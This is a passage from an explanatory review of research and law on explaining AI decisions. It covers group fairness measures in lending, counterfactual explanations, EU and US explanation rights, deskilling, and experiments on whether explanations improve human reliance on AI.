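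Explanations contribute directly to informational fairness, but they don't by themselves make a procedure fair. A bank that wrote "We refused you because of your surname" would be giving an honest and specific reason for an unfair procedure. Explanations support procedural fairness if applicants can use them to correct their files, but they change outcomes only if somebody acts on them.

### Measuring outcomes across groups

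Auditors usually measure outcome fairness by comparing groups. Suppose a bank tests its model on 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and somehow knows who would have repaid, including the people it refused. In group A, the model approves 48 of the 80 applicants who would repay and 2 of the 20 who would default. In group B, it approves 24 of the 40 who would repay and 6 of the 60 who would default.

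| Measure | How to calculate it | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Approved ÷ all applicants | 50/100 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% | 20 points |
| True positive rate | Approved who would repay ÷ all who would repay | 48/80 = 60% | 24/40 = 60% | 0 |
| False positive rate | Approved who would default ÷ all who would default | 2/20 = 10% | 6/60 = 10% | 0 |
| Positive predictive value | Approved who would repay ÷ all approved | 48/50 = 96% | 24/30 = 80% | 16 points |

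The model treats the groups equally by two of the four measures. An applicant who would repay has the same chance of approval in either group, but group B gets far fewer loans, and a larger share of its approved borrowers default.

The bank can't remove all the differences by adjusting the model. To match group A's selection rate, it would have to approve 50 people from group B. Only 40 people in group B would repay, so at least 10 of those approved would default, and the false positive rate would be at least 17%. The calculation doesn't show which differences matter, so the bank has to decide. If people in group B default more often because employers underpay them, equal error rates may not seem fair enough.

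### Perceived fairness

Researchers typically measure perceived fairness by having participants read about a decision and then rate statements such as "The bank's procedure was fair" or "The bank gave me an adequate reason" from 1 to 7. The ratings can cover all three kinds of fairness, but they measure only people's opinions of fairness.

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, studied whether people equate fairness with equal results. They asked 85 people to rate imaginary systems for detecting cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three systems trained on both groups. One was 88% accurate for everyone, one was 83% accurate for everyone, and one kept the original 88% and 78%.

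Participants preferred systems with equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate, or when they didn't know the models' accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to rate the system that preserved the difference as fairer, even though the system with 88% accuracy for everyone would have helped patients of Race B without harming the others. Perhaps participants thought the gap reflected a real difference in how hard the cancers were to detect, and that a fair system should preserve it.

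The participants came from a university's computing department, its graduate dormitories and online data science groups, so their views may not be typical. The study still illustrates why an auditor needs both group measures and a survey.

Perceived fairness can also change while the procedure stays the same. Tong and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people rate algorithms as fairer when the decision goes their way, and a bank might raise its fairness ratings by writing more politely. A high rating therefore isn't evidence that the bank treated an applicant fairly. The ratings are still worth collecting, because an applicant who thinks the process is rigged may not appeal, even with good grounds.

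### Counterfactuals as a route to a different answer

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to help decision subjects without revealing how the whole model works. They wanted a counterfactual to help someone understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better result (known as recourse).

To find the closest application that gets the desired score, their method minimises

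λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first part grows as f(x′) moves further from y′, and d measures the distance between the two applications. λ sets how much weight the first part gets, and the algorithm raises it until the score is close enough to y′. To calculate d, the algorithm can divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between applicants, then add up the results.

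The closest version isn't always one the applicant can reach. Suppose she could get under the bank's limit either by using 33 percentage points less of her credit or by having accounts that were six years older. If credit use typically varies by 11 points and account age by three years, the distances are 33/11 = 3 and 6/3 = 2, so the algorithm picks the older accounts. This explanation is accurate, because the model would have approved her with older accounts, but she can act on it only by waiting six years.

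Other counterfactuals fail because changing one fact about a person can change another. A letter might advise an applicant to earn more, but if she changes jobs to do so, the model may count her short time in the new job against her. The bank may also have replaced the model by the time she reapplies.

Designers can limit the search to things people can change, by amounts they could manage. This makes recourse more practical, but it can also hide grounds for a challenge. If the model would have approved the same application from a man, a woman can't act on that by changing her application, but she could use it in a discrimination complaint. To support both recourse and challenges, a bank would have to run separate searches, one limited to changes the applicant can make and another that tests characteristics such as sex.

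### What the law requires, and of whom

European and American laws already give some applicants a right to know the reasons for a decision. Most of these rules serve the applicant, though some are meant to help auditors or the people who use AI systems.

| Rule | What it requires or permits | Whom it mainly helps, and how |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | An organisation must explain certain fully automated decisions | The applicant, to understand and contest the decision |
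| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation that uses a high-risk system must explain the system's role and the decision | The applicant, to understand a decision that a person may have made with AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 4a | Organisations may use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions | The auditor, to compare groups |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | The officer, to interpret the output and know when to overrule it |
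| US Regulation B | A lender must give specific reasons for a refusal | The applicant, to correct errors or improve a later application |

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them under a contract or with consent, Article 22 gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 entitle them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

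The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract. A mobile operator had refused a woman, named only as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The credit company told her that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

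The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation was mainly meant to let her express her view and contest the decision. It had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. But the complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it.

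Under this standard, an explanation must be accurate as well as usable. "We gave your data equal weighting" is easy to read, but it fails if it doesn't describe what happened. The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person affected how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

The duty fell on the company that produced the score, even though the mobile operator had refused the contract. According to Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs To Be Provided To Data Subjects*, the court had ruled in an earlier case, SCHUFA, that a score itself counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. An agency could therefore owe a loan applicant an explanation if the loan officer nearly always followed its score, but this right might not apply at all if the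 officer really weighed each file for herself.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more decisions involving human judgement, because it applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. A person can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. If a loan officer had refused her loan for a reason other than the score, a chart of the score would not be enough. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

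Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, gives that as the general date of application and makes no exception for Article 86. But the article may have little effect yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying systems such as credit-scoring models as high-risk, and the oversight duties in Article 14, until 2 December 2027. The regulation also exempts systems already in use by that date unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before December 2027, and perhaps not afterwards if it keeps its old model.

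The same amendments made audits easier. An auditor can't compare approval rates by ethnicity without knowing applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law makes difficult to collect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the new Article 4a extends the permission to use such data for detecting bias to all AI systems. But the article doesn't require banks to check for bias in systems they only use. The GDPR may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that proposed amendments were still under negotiation when the AI Act changes took effect in July 2026.

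American lenders have a narrower duty that applies whether a person or a model makes the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender can't just say that her score was too low. In the running example, the lender might cite high credit use and too many recent inquiries, but it wouldn't have to tell her how much less credit she should use.

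The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, has withdrawn its advice on applying it to AI. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) said that lenders may not choose reasons from a sample checklist when none of them accurately describes why the model refused someone. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists this circular among the withdrawn documents. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency also withdrew an earlier circular on complex algorithms on 12 May 2025. The regulation still requires lenders to give specific reasons.

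A later change matters more to auditors. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that on 21 July 2026 the regulation stopped recognising disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account by a consumer-law centre, lists the same main changes. Neither lists a change to refusal notices, so applicants should still get reasons. But if a neutral lending rule approved 50% of one group and 30% of another, the gap alone would no longer breach Regulation B. An auditor could still treat the gap as a reason to check for deliberate discrimination or whether another law applies.

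### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet Austria argued that it didn't have to give CK further information because that information was a trade secret. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy a model that took years to develop, and applicants who knew the exact cut-offs might find ways to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. Interpretable models make the conflict between secrecy and explanation worse, because anyone who can read a lending model made of two rules can also copy it.

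An explanation can also reveal information about other customers. An expert appointed by the Viennese court wanted the company to give CK a list of scores from the months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company had described its method truthfully. Explaining a loan refusal by citing a similar past case raises the same problem, since the applicant might recognise the other borrower.

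The CJEU ruled that a company can't simply refuse access when it claims the information contains a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow a blanket rule like this.

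Under this arrangement, someone who has the power to demand the formula can check it, while the applicant gets an explanation she can read. A counterfactual suits the arrangement because it reveals little beyond how the model would treat one altered file, though someone who collected thousands of counterfactuals might be able to build a fairly accurate copy of the model.

The procedure can be very slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. The CJEU gave its judgment more than five years later, and the court in Vienna still had to decide what the company should tell her. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long, so most will depend on the explanation a company gives them without a court case.

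## The case for putting learning first

A loan officer who uses a scoring model for five years will judge thousands of applications with it. If learning is the main goal, the bank should want her to become better at lending over that time, even without the model.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) argue that skilled people are better at recognising and overriding an AI's mistakes and can apply what they know to new situations. A skilled officer could assess an applicant whose kind of income was absent from the model's training data, and could keep working through an outage.

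Her accuracy with the model doesn't show whether she is gaining this skill. An officer who always followed an accurate score would make good decisions for years without learning anything about lending. She might even lose skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a contested study of colonoscopies in which experienced doctors may have lost theirs.

### Learning about lending and learning about the model

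The officer can learn about lending, for example that several recent credit inquiries often come before a default. She can also learn how the model behaves, for example that it makes errors on newly self-employed applicants. Both kinds of knowledge help while she has the model. During an outage, only her knowledge of lending helps, and if the bank buys a different model, what she learned about the old one may mislead her.

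The bank can test what she has learned about lending by giving her new applications without scores and comparing her answers with the known outcomes. It can test what she has learned about the model by asking her to predict the scores. If her accuracy when using the model rises from one year to the next, either kind of learning could be the cause. The case for putting learning first rests on learning the subject matter, here lending, because knowing how the model behaves already counts towards understanding and calibrated reliance.

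### Explanations without recommendations

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn about a subject as a by-product of getting help with decisions (incidental learning). They showed participants pairs of meals and asked which contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for instance that avocados are a significant source of fat.

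Participants answered three questions about each of eight facts, in random order. The first question measured what they already knew, the second came with some form of support, and the third measured what they had learned. The learning score is the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

(accuracy on the third questions − accuracy on the first) ÷ (1 − accuracy on the first)

Someone who went from 50% to 75% would score 0.5. If accuracy fell, the researchers divided the fall by the starting accuracy instead. They calculated the immediate benefit the same way, using the second questions.

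Every experiment had two comparison conditions without AI. In one, participants found out only whether their answer was right. In the other, they also read a short explanation after answering. The AI condition differed between experiments.

| AI support | Participants | Immediate benefit | Learning with AI | Learning with "right or wrong" only | Learning with an explanation after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
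| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then both | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

People made better decisions with each of the three kinds of AI support, but only those who saw the explanation without a recommendation learned significantly more than people who were just told whether they were right. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the experiment with new participants and got the same result.

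They think the recommendation let people skip the explanation. Someone who sees only "Avocados are a significant source of fat" has to look for the avocado and work out which meal to choose, but someone who also sees the recommended meal can click on it without doing either. An earlier study of navigation aids found something similar. People who saw their position on a map navigated equally well with or without arrows telling them where to turn, but they learned more about the area without the arrows.

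*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) draws the same distinction between tasks. A person can complete a "verdict task" by copying the AI's answer, but must examine the evidence to answer a "check-requiring" task correctly, even when the AI's verdict is right.

Seeing the answer can't fully explain why people learned so little. In the comparison condition with explanations, participants also found out whether they were right, and they learned well. They may have paid more attention because the explanation came as feedback on their own answer, or because they thought a human expert had written it. It is more surprising that people learned so little when they answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that these participants simply accepted or rejected the recommendation.

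The explanations in this experiment were also unusually easy to use, because with only two meals to choose from, a fact about avocados nearly reveals the answer. The simulated AI was always right and each session typically took about six minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens when explanations contain errors or whether people remember the facts a month later. A loan officer who saw only the bar chart, without the 34%, would have a harder task and might learn less or make worse decisions.

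Later work supports the idea that AI help doesn't automatically teach people. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), people did better while they had AI help, but afterwards did no better than before. Explanations made no noticeable difference. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, people's later skill was more closely linked to how much they reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked the AI for help.

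### Explanations that address a likely mistake

Buçinca and colleagues kept the AI's recommendation but changed the explanation. Their version compares the AI's choice with the one the person would probably have made, whereas an ordinary explanation lists the reasons for the AI's choice. Miller found that people usually want this kind of contrast.

Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictitious people. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old woman who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommended Pilates and noted that many people would choose resistance training. It explained that resistance training may build more muscle but that Pilates does more for flexibility.

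To predict the likely answer, the researchers first collected 100 choices from 20 people who had no AI. They described how well each exercise suited each character in intensity, goals and preferences, and trained a simple model to find how much weight people gave to each aspect. An exercise's score is

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

where each g is the exercise's fit on one aspect and each w is the weight of that aspect. The highest-scoring exercise, other than the one the AI recommends, is the likely human answer.

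A second set of weights came from an exercise scientist's judgements. The system uses these weights to compare the two exercises aspect by aspect and find where the AI's choice is better and where the likely human answer is better. GPT-4 then turns the differences into a short text. The model that predicts the human answer was rough, and given two exercises, it correctly predicted which one a person would favour 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

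The main experiment had 628 participants. Each made five choices without help, fourteen with whatever support their group received, and five more without help. The AI was wrong in four of the fourteen.

| Support during the fourteen choices | Right answers afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Comparison with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
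| Comparison with the person's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
| Comparison with the predicted answer | 47% | 58% |

People who saw the comparison with the predicted answer learned significantly more than those who saw an ordinary explanation, after adjustment for how well they did at the start. The two groups were about equally accurate while they had the AI, at 56% and 58% respectively. This is good evidence that people can learn from an explanation even when it comes with a recommendation.

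The evidence that the alternative has to be the person's likely answer is weaker. Using the predicted answer as the alternative worked only marginally better than using a random one, and not significantly better than using the person's actual first answer. Perhaps any sensible comparison helps. The comparison with the group that had no AI is also slightly unfair, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% only from the AI groups.

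The participants who learned most were no better at rejecting the AI's wrong advice, so the experiment doesn't show that greater skill led to better oversight. This matters because catching errors is one of the main reasons for wanting skilled people. The test was hard, though, because the AI's wrong recommendations were answers that people were likely to give anyway, and the alternative shown beside them was also wrong.

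How competent people felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, so a bank can't use a questionnaire in place of a test taken without the AI. The timing of the test also matters. Buçinca and colleagues tested people in the same session, while *Althea* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, tested its participants again about ten days later.

A bank could predict its officers' likely answers from their past decisions. But Buçinca and colleagues expect comparisons to help most when there are many options, so they may help less with loans, where the alternative to approval is obvious. They also warn that people could learn false information from these comparisons if the AI's reasons are wrong. An officer who learned lending from a biased model might keep its bias after the bank replaced the model.

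### Four effects of using a system repeatedly

Neither experiment lasted long enough to show the effects of years of assistance. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines four effects that a longer trial could measure. Suppose that, in the twelfth month of a trial, officers who have never seen the model's scores judge 70% of applications correctly. Those seeing scores for the first time get 80% right, and those who have had them all year get 84%. Officers who had scores until the previous month and now work without them get 64%.

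| Effect | Who is compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always assisted and never assisted | 84 − 70 = +14 points |
| Immediate | Assisted for the first time and never assisted | 80 − 70 = +10 points |
| Habituation | Always assisted and assisted for the first time | 84 − 80 = +4 points |
| Skilling | Assistance just withdrawn and never assisted | 64 − 70 = −6 points |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A bank that measured only the global effect would see a 14-point gain and might never notice that its officers had become worse at judging applications on their own. The positive habituation effect and the negative skilling effect suggest that the officers learned to work with the model but not to judge loans themselves.

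The skilling effect compares officers with colleagues who never had assistance, not with their own earlier performance, so it can be negative for new officers who have not got worse. If a year of unassisted practice would have raised their accuracy from 60% to 70%, and those who relied on the model stay at 60% without it, the skilling effect is −10 points.

In some trials, researchers decide at random for each application whether the officer sees the score. Each officer therefore works both with and without it, and what she has learned or forgotten while using the model carries over to the cases without it. If this mixed experience produced the full effects in the example, the officers would be right in 84% of cases with the score and 64% without it. The researchers would report a benefit of 20 points instead of 14, and the extra 6 points would come from the officers' loss of skill.

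Such a trial can be misleading even if nobody loses any skill. Officers who see only half the scores may not get as used to the model as they would in normal work. Wang and Baiocchi calculate that the trial would then underestimate the benefit if people gradually learn when to trust a model, and overestimate it if they come to ignore a good one.

Their solution is to randomise people instead of cases, and to stagger the dates when assistance starts and stops. Some officers always have the score, some never do, some gain it partway through and some lose it partway through. In the twelfth month, the bank can compare all four groups from the example under the same economic conditions. It can also keep following the officers who lost the score to see whether they recover after a few weeks.

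This design, a "stepped double wedge", needs many participants because it divides them among so many schedules. Wang and Baiocchi simulated people becoming over-reliant on a model. To estimate the global effect more accurately than switching between cases did, the design needed about 175 decision-makers when past exposure had a strong influence and almost 3,700 when the influence was weak. The median trial in their review had 89. Officers in the same branch can also influence each other, and the design assumes the model stays the same throughout, which is often untrue of a language model.

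These difficulties may help explain why few researchers have studied long-term effects. Of the 274 trials in the review, only 51 examined how the effect of assistance changed with repeated use or whether it lasted after the assistance ended.

An outage can sometimes be a rough substitute for a trial. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 15% on average. NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI* reports that when the system went down, agents who had been using it still did better than those who never had. The agents seem to have gained skill from using the assistant, though they may instead have remembered useful answers to common questions, which would help less with loan applications.

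### Do people still need the skill?

Critics can reply that losing a skill often does little harm. Few people mind that owning a calculator has made them worse at long division. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) accepts this example but argues that people should avoid losing "fundamental skills". In an essay quoted in The Week's *‘The worry is far from fanciful’*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah describes deskilling as a mixture of losses, "some costly, some trivial, some oddly generative".

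The usual argument for putting learning first is that people are the backup when AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) treats workers' skill as something a firm needs during those failures, and points out that more reliable systems can erode it. But more reliable systems also fail less often, so anyone who makes this argument has to show that the failures are frequent or serious enough to matter.

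The worked example shows how demanding this can be. Assistance adds 14 points when the model is available and subtracts 6 when it isn't. If the model is unavailable for 1% of decisions, an error during an outage would have to be about 230 times as costly as an ordinary one before the bank would be better off without assistance. That is hard to believe for consumer loans, which can usually wait until the system is working again, but easier to believe for emergency medicine.

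Skill might also help officers catch the model's mistakes on ordinary days. The 84% already reflects the mistakes they failed to catch, so the defender would have to show that more skilled officers could do better than 84% with the same model. The defender also has to show that explanations are a sensible way to maintain skill, since regular practice on old loans with known outcomes might work better.

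This burden of proof is lighter when learning requires no trade-off. In the exercise experiment, people learned more from comparisons without becoming significantly less accurate, so even a small chance of needing the skill would be a reason to prefer the comparisons.

The case for such explanations is stronger for new staff, because they have not yet learned the skill that experienced officers might lose. In interviews for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), less experienced workers needed more detailed explanations to learn how to think through a case, while experts could find the same detail a nuisance. One healthcare worker said the tools had been too opaque to learn from during her training, so she developed her judgement in other ways and learned to use the tools afterwards.

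## Whether understanding a model leads to better reliance and decisions

People who argue for one goal often expect it to bring the others with it. A loan officer reads the bar chart beside a score and learns how the model works. She then trusts the model where it is reliable, follows its good advice, overrules its bad advice and makes better decisions:

explanation → understanding → calibrated trust → appropriate reliance → better decisions

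Any of these steps can fail, so a bank can't concentrate only on making its model understandable and expect the rest to follow. The officer may misread the chart, understand the model but still trust it too much, or distrust a score and follow it anyway. Few experiments measure every step. Most change the explanation and measure one or two of its supposed effects, so it matters which effects they measure.

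### Predicting a model without correcting it

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can predict its output. Across four experiments, a total of 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

In the first experiment, everyone who had a model saw the same predictions for the same apartments, and only the presentation differed. The model used either two facts (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. For each version, some participants saw the formula, including how many dollars it added for each bathroom, and others saw a black box. A fifth group had no model.

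After ten practice apartments, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict for a new apartment, saw its prediction and then estimated the real price. The guess tested their understanding of the model, and the distance between their final estimate and the model's prediction showed how closely they followed it.

People who saw the two-fact formula were significantly better at predicting the model's output than the other groups. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were.

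The researchers also included an apartment that the model badly overpriced. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment with three. People who had seen the formula could have spotted this, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw a black box.

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Did seeing the formula make the large error harder to correct? |
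|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to typical American levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they met the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so many numbers that they missed the odd layout. The last two experiments fit this explanation, since both gave people a reason to look at the apartment itself. People may also have stuck to their own guess of what the model would predict. That can't be the whole explanation, because the harm returned in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing.

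The researchers had used the formula to design the trap, because they could see from it at once that the model would overvalue bathrooms. So understanding the model helped people who were looking for its mistakes, but nothing prompted the participants to look as they priced one apartment after another. A bank might therefore benefit more from a readable model when its risk team tests it than when an officer works through her files.

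These experiments used one simple kind of model and very few apartments with large errors. For a less unusual apartment, with two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's prediction. But Röber and colleagues' 2026 experiment on Dutch house prices also found that understanding and use did not improve together. Ranges helped people use the AI's estimates without making them measurably better at predicting those estimates.

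### Explanations that make advice more convincing

If an AI is much more accurate than people, an explanation can improve their decisions just by making them more willing to defer to the AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers, with about 100 completing each version of each task. Each participant either judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

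Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, usually highlighted words in the reviews or, for the LSAT questions, a short argument written by an expert. On the reviews, the researchers paid a bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time when working alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. When highlights for the recommended answer were added, they were right 88% of the time. No explanation significantly improved accuracy over the recommendation and confidence alone in any of the three tasks.

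These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw its reasons did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy to judge without the AI. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the obvious errors and became more careful.

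They also tried showing reasons for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. As the researchers had hoped, people then agreed with the AI less often in those cases. But people who doubt the AI still have to solve the problem themselves, and their final accuracy did not improve.

The experiment didn't test whether participants understood the AI, so we can't tell whether the explanations failed to inform them or informed them without improving their judgement. Guo, Ustun and Hullman's reanalysis also suggests that the highlights had little to add on the reviews. But on the LSAT, Cohen and colleagues found in 2026 that a language model's explanations helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones. Explanations therefore don't always make people more likely to accept right and wrong answers alike, although the two experiments used different AI systems and explanations.

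### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Online workers may lack the knowledge to recognise a bad explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 people who should have had it, all hospital doctors, nurse practitioners or physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

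Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI's predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanation was a heatmap on the chest X-ray, highlighting the areas that influenced the model's prediction.

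*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith's article for the University of Michigan, describes a study by researchers there. Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not help clinicians recover, even though they visibly highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. A hospital that tested the heatmaps only with the accurate model would have found that they helped and missed this danger.

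To use the heatmap as a warning, a clinician had to notice that it marked bone, realise that bone density was a sign of age rather than pneumonia, and discount the prediction. Jabbour thinks clinicians had difficulty understanding both the explanation and what it implied about the model. That is plausible, but the accuracy figures would look the same if many clinicians had barely glanced at the heatmaps.

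Even noticing a model's bias may not be enough to use its advice well, since people in von Felten and colleagues' experiment also rejected much of the good advice from the model that over-diagnosed dengue fever.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that over-reliance depends on a trade-off and isn't simply how people respond to AI. They think people weigh the effort of engaging with a problem against the value of a right answer, often without being aware of it. Someone can solve the problem herself, use the explanation to check the AI's answer, or accept the answer with almost no effort.

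A simplified calculation shows how this would work. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and each right answer is worth an amount b. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer gets 0.8b on average. If she engages, she always finds the right answer but spends effort worth c, so she gets b − c. Engaging is worthwhile when

b − c > 0.8b, or c < 0.2b

If a right answer is worth 50 cents, she will put in up to 10 cents' worth of effort. Suppose solving the problem herself takes 15 cents' worth and checking the explanation takes 5. She accepts the AI's answer if there is no explanation, but checks the explanation if there is one.

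If the problem were easy and took only 3 cents' worth of effort to solve, the explanation would make no difference, because she would catch the AI's errors anyway. It would also make no difference on the hard problem if checking the answer took 12 cents' worth of effort. An explanation reduces over-reliance only when solving the problem takes too much effort but checking the answer does not.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. In some versions it also showed its path, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

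| Comparison | Participants | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path or no explanation | 340 | Lower with the path in large mazes, no clear difference in small and medium ones |
| Highlighted path or written directions | 340, half of them from the first study | Lower with the highlighted path in medium and large mazes |
| Path that turned blue after crossing a wall | 15 | 0% |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent for each right answer | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus |

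The comparison with written directions is especially good evidence. Directions such as "left, up, right" describe the same path as the highlights, but people have to trace them through the maze step by step. People given these directions over-relied on the AI no less than people given no explanation. A further study, with 76 people, measured how much money an explanation was worth to participants. They valued explanations more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

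The researchers had also expected the highlights to reduce over-reliance in medium mazes, but this did not happen. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. They may be right, but the same explanation could fit any disappointing result unless someone had measured the effort beforehand.

The account may also explain why highlights had so little effect in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. To check whether the highlighted words represent a beer review fairly, a person has to read the review, which is most of the task.

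The maze experiments show that explanations can improve reliance, but not that they do so by helping people understand the model. A participant who sees the path cross a wall knows the answer is wrong without knowing anything about how the AI chose it. The explanation improves her reliance by letting her check the answer, as Fok and Weld would expect.

Few lending explanations work like this. But a bar chart could at least let the officer quickly check the facts behind the score. For example, clicking on "three recent inquiries" could open the credit record and show whose inquiries they were.

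### Two meta-analyses that measured different things

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published in 74 papers between January 2020 and June 2023. It examines performance, the last step in the chain. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well people did with the AI.

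Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results.

Neither result differed significantly between experiments with and without explanations. This is weaker evidence against explanations than it sounds, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and their results varied enormously. Helpful and harmful explanations could cancel out in the average, as the cost-benefit account would predict. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on things like the type of AI, but had too few experiments to test this.

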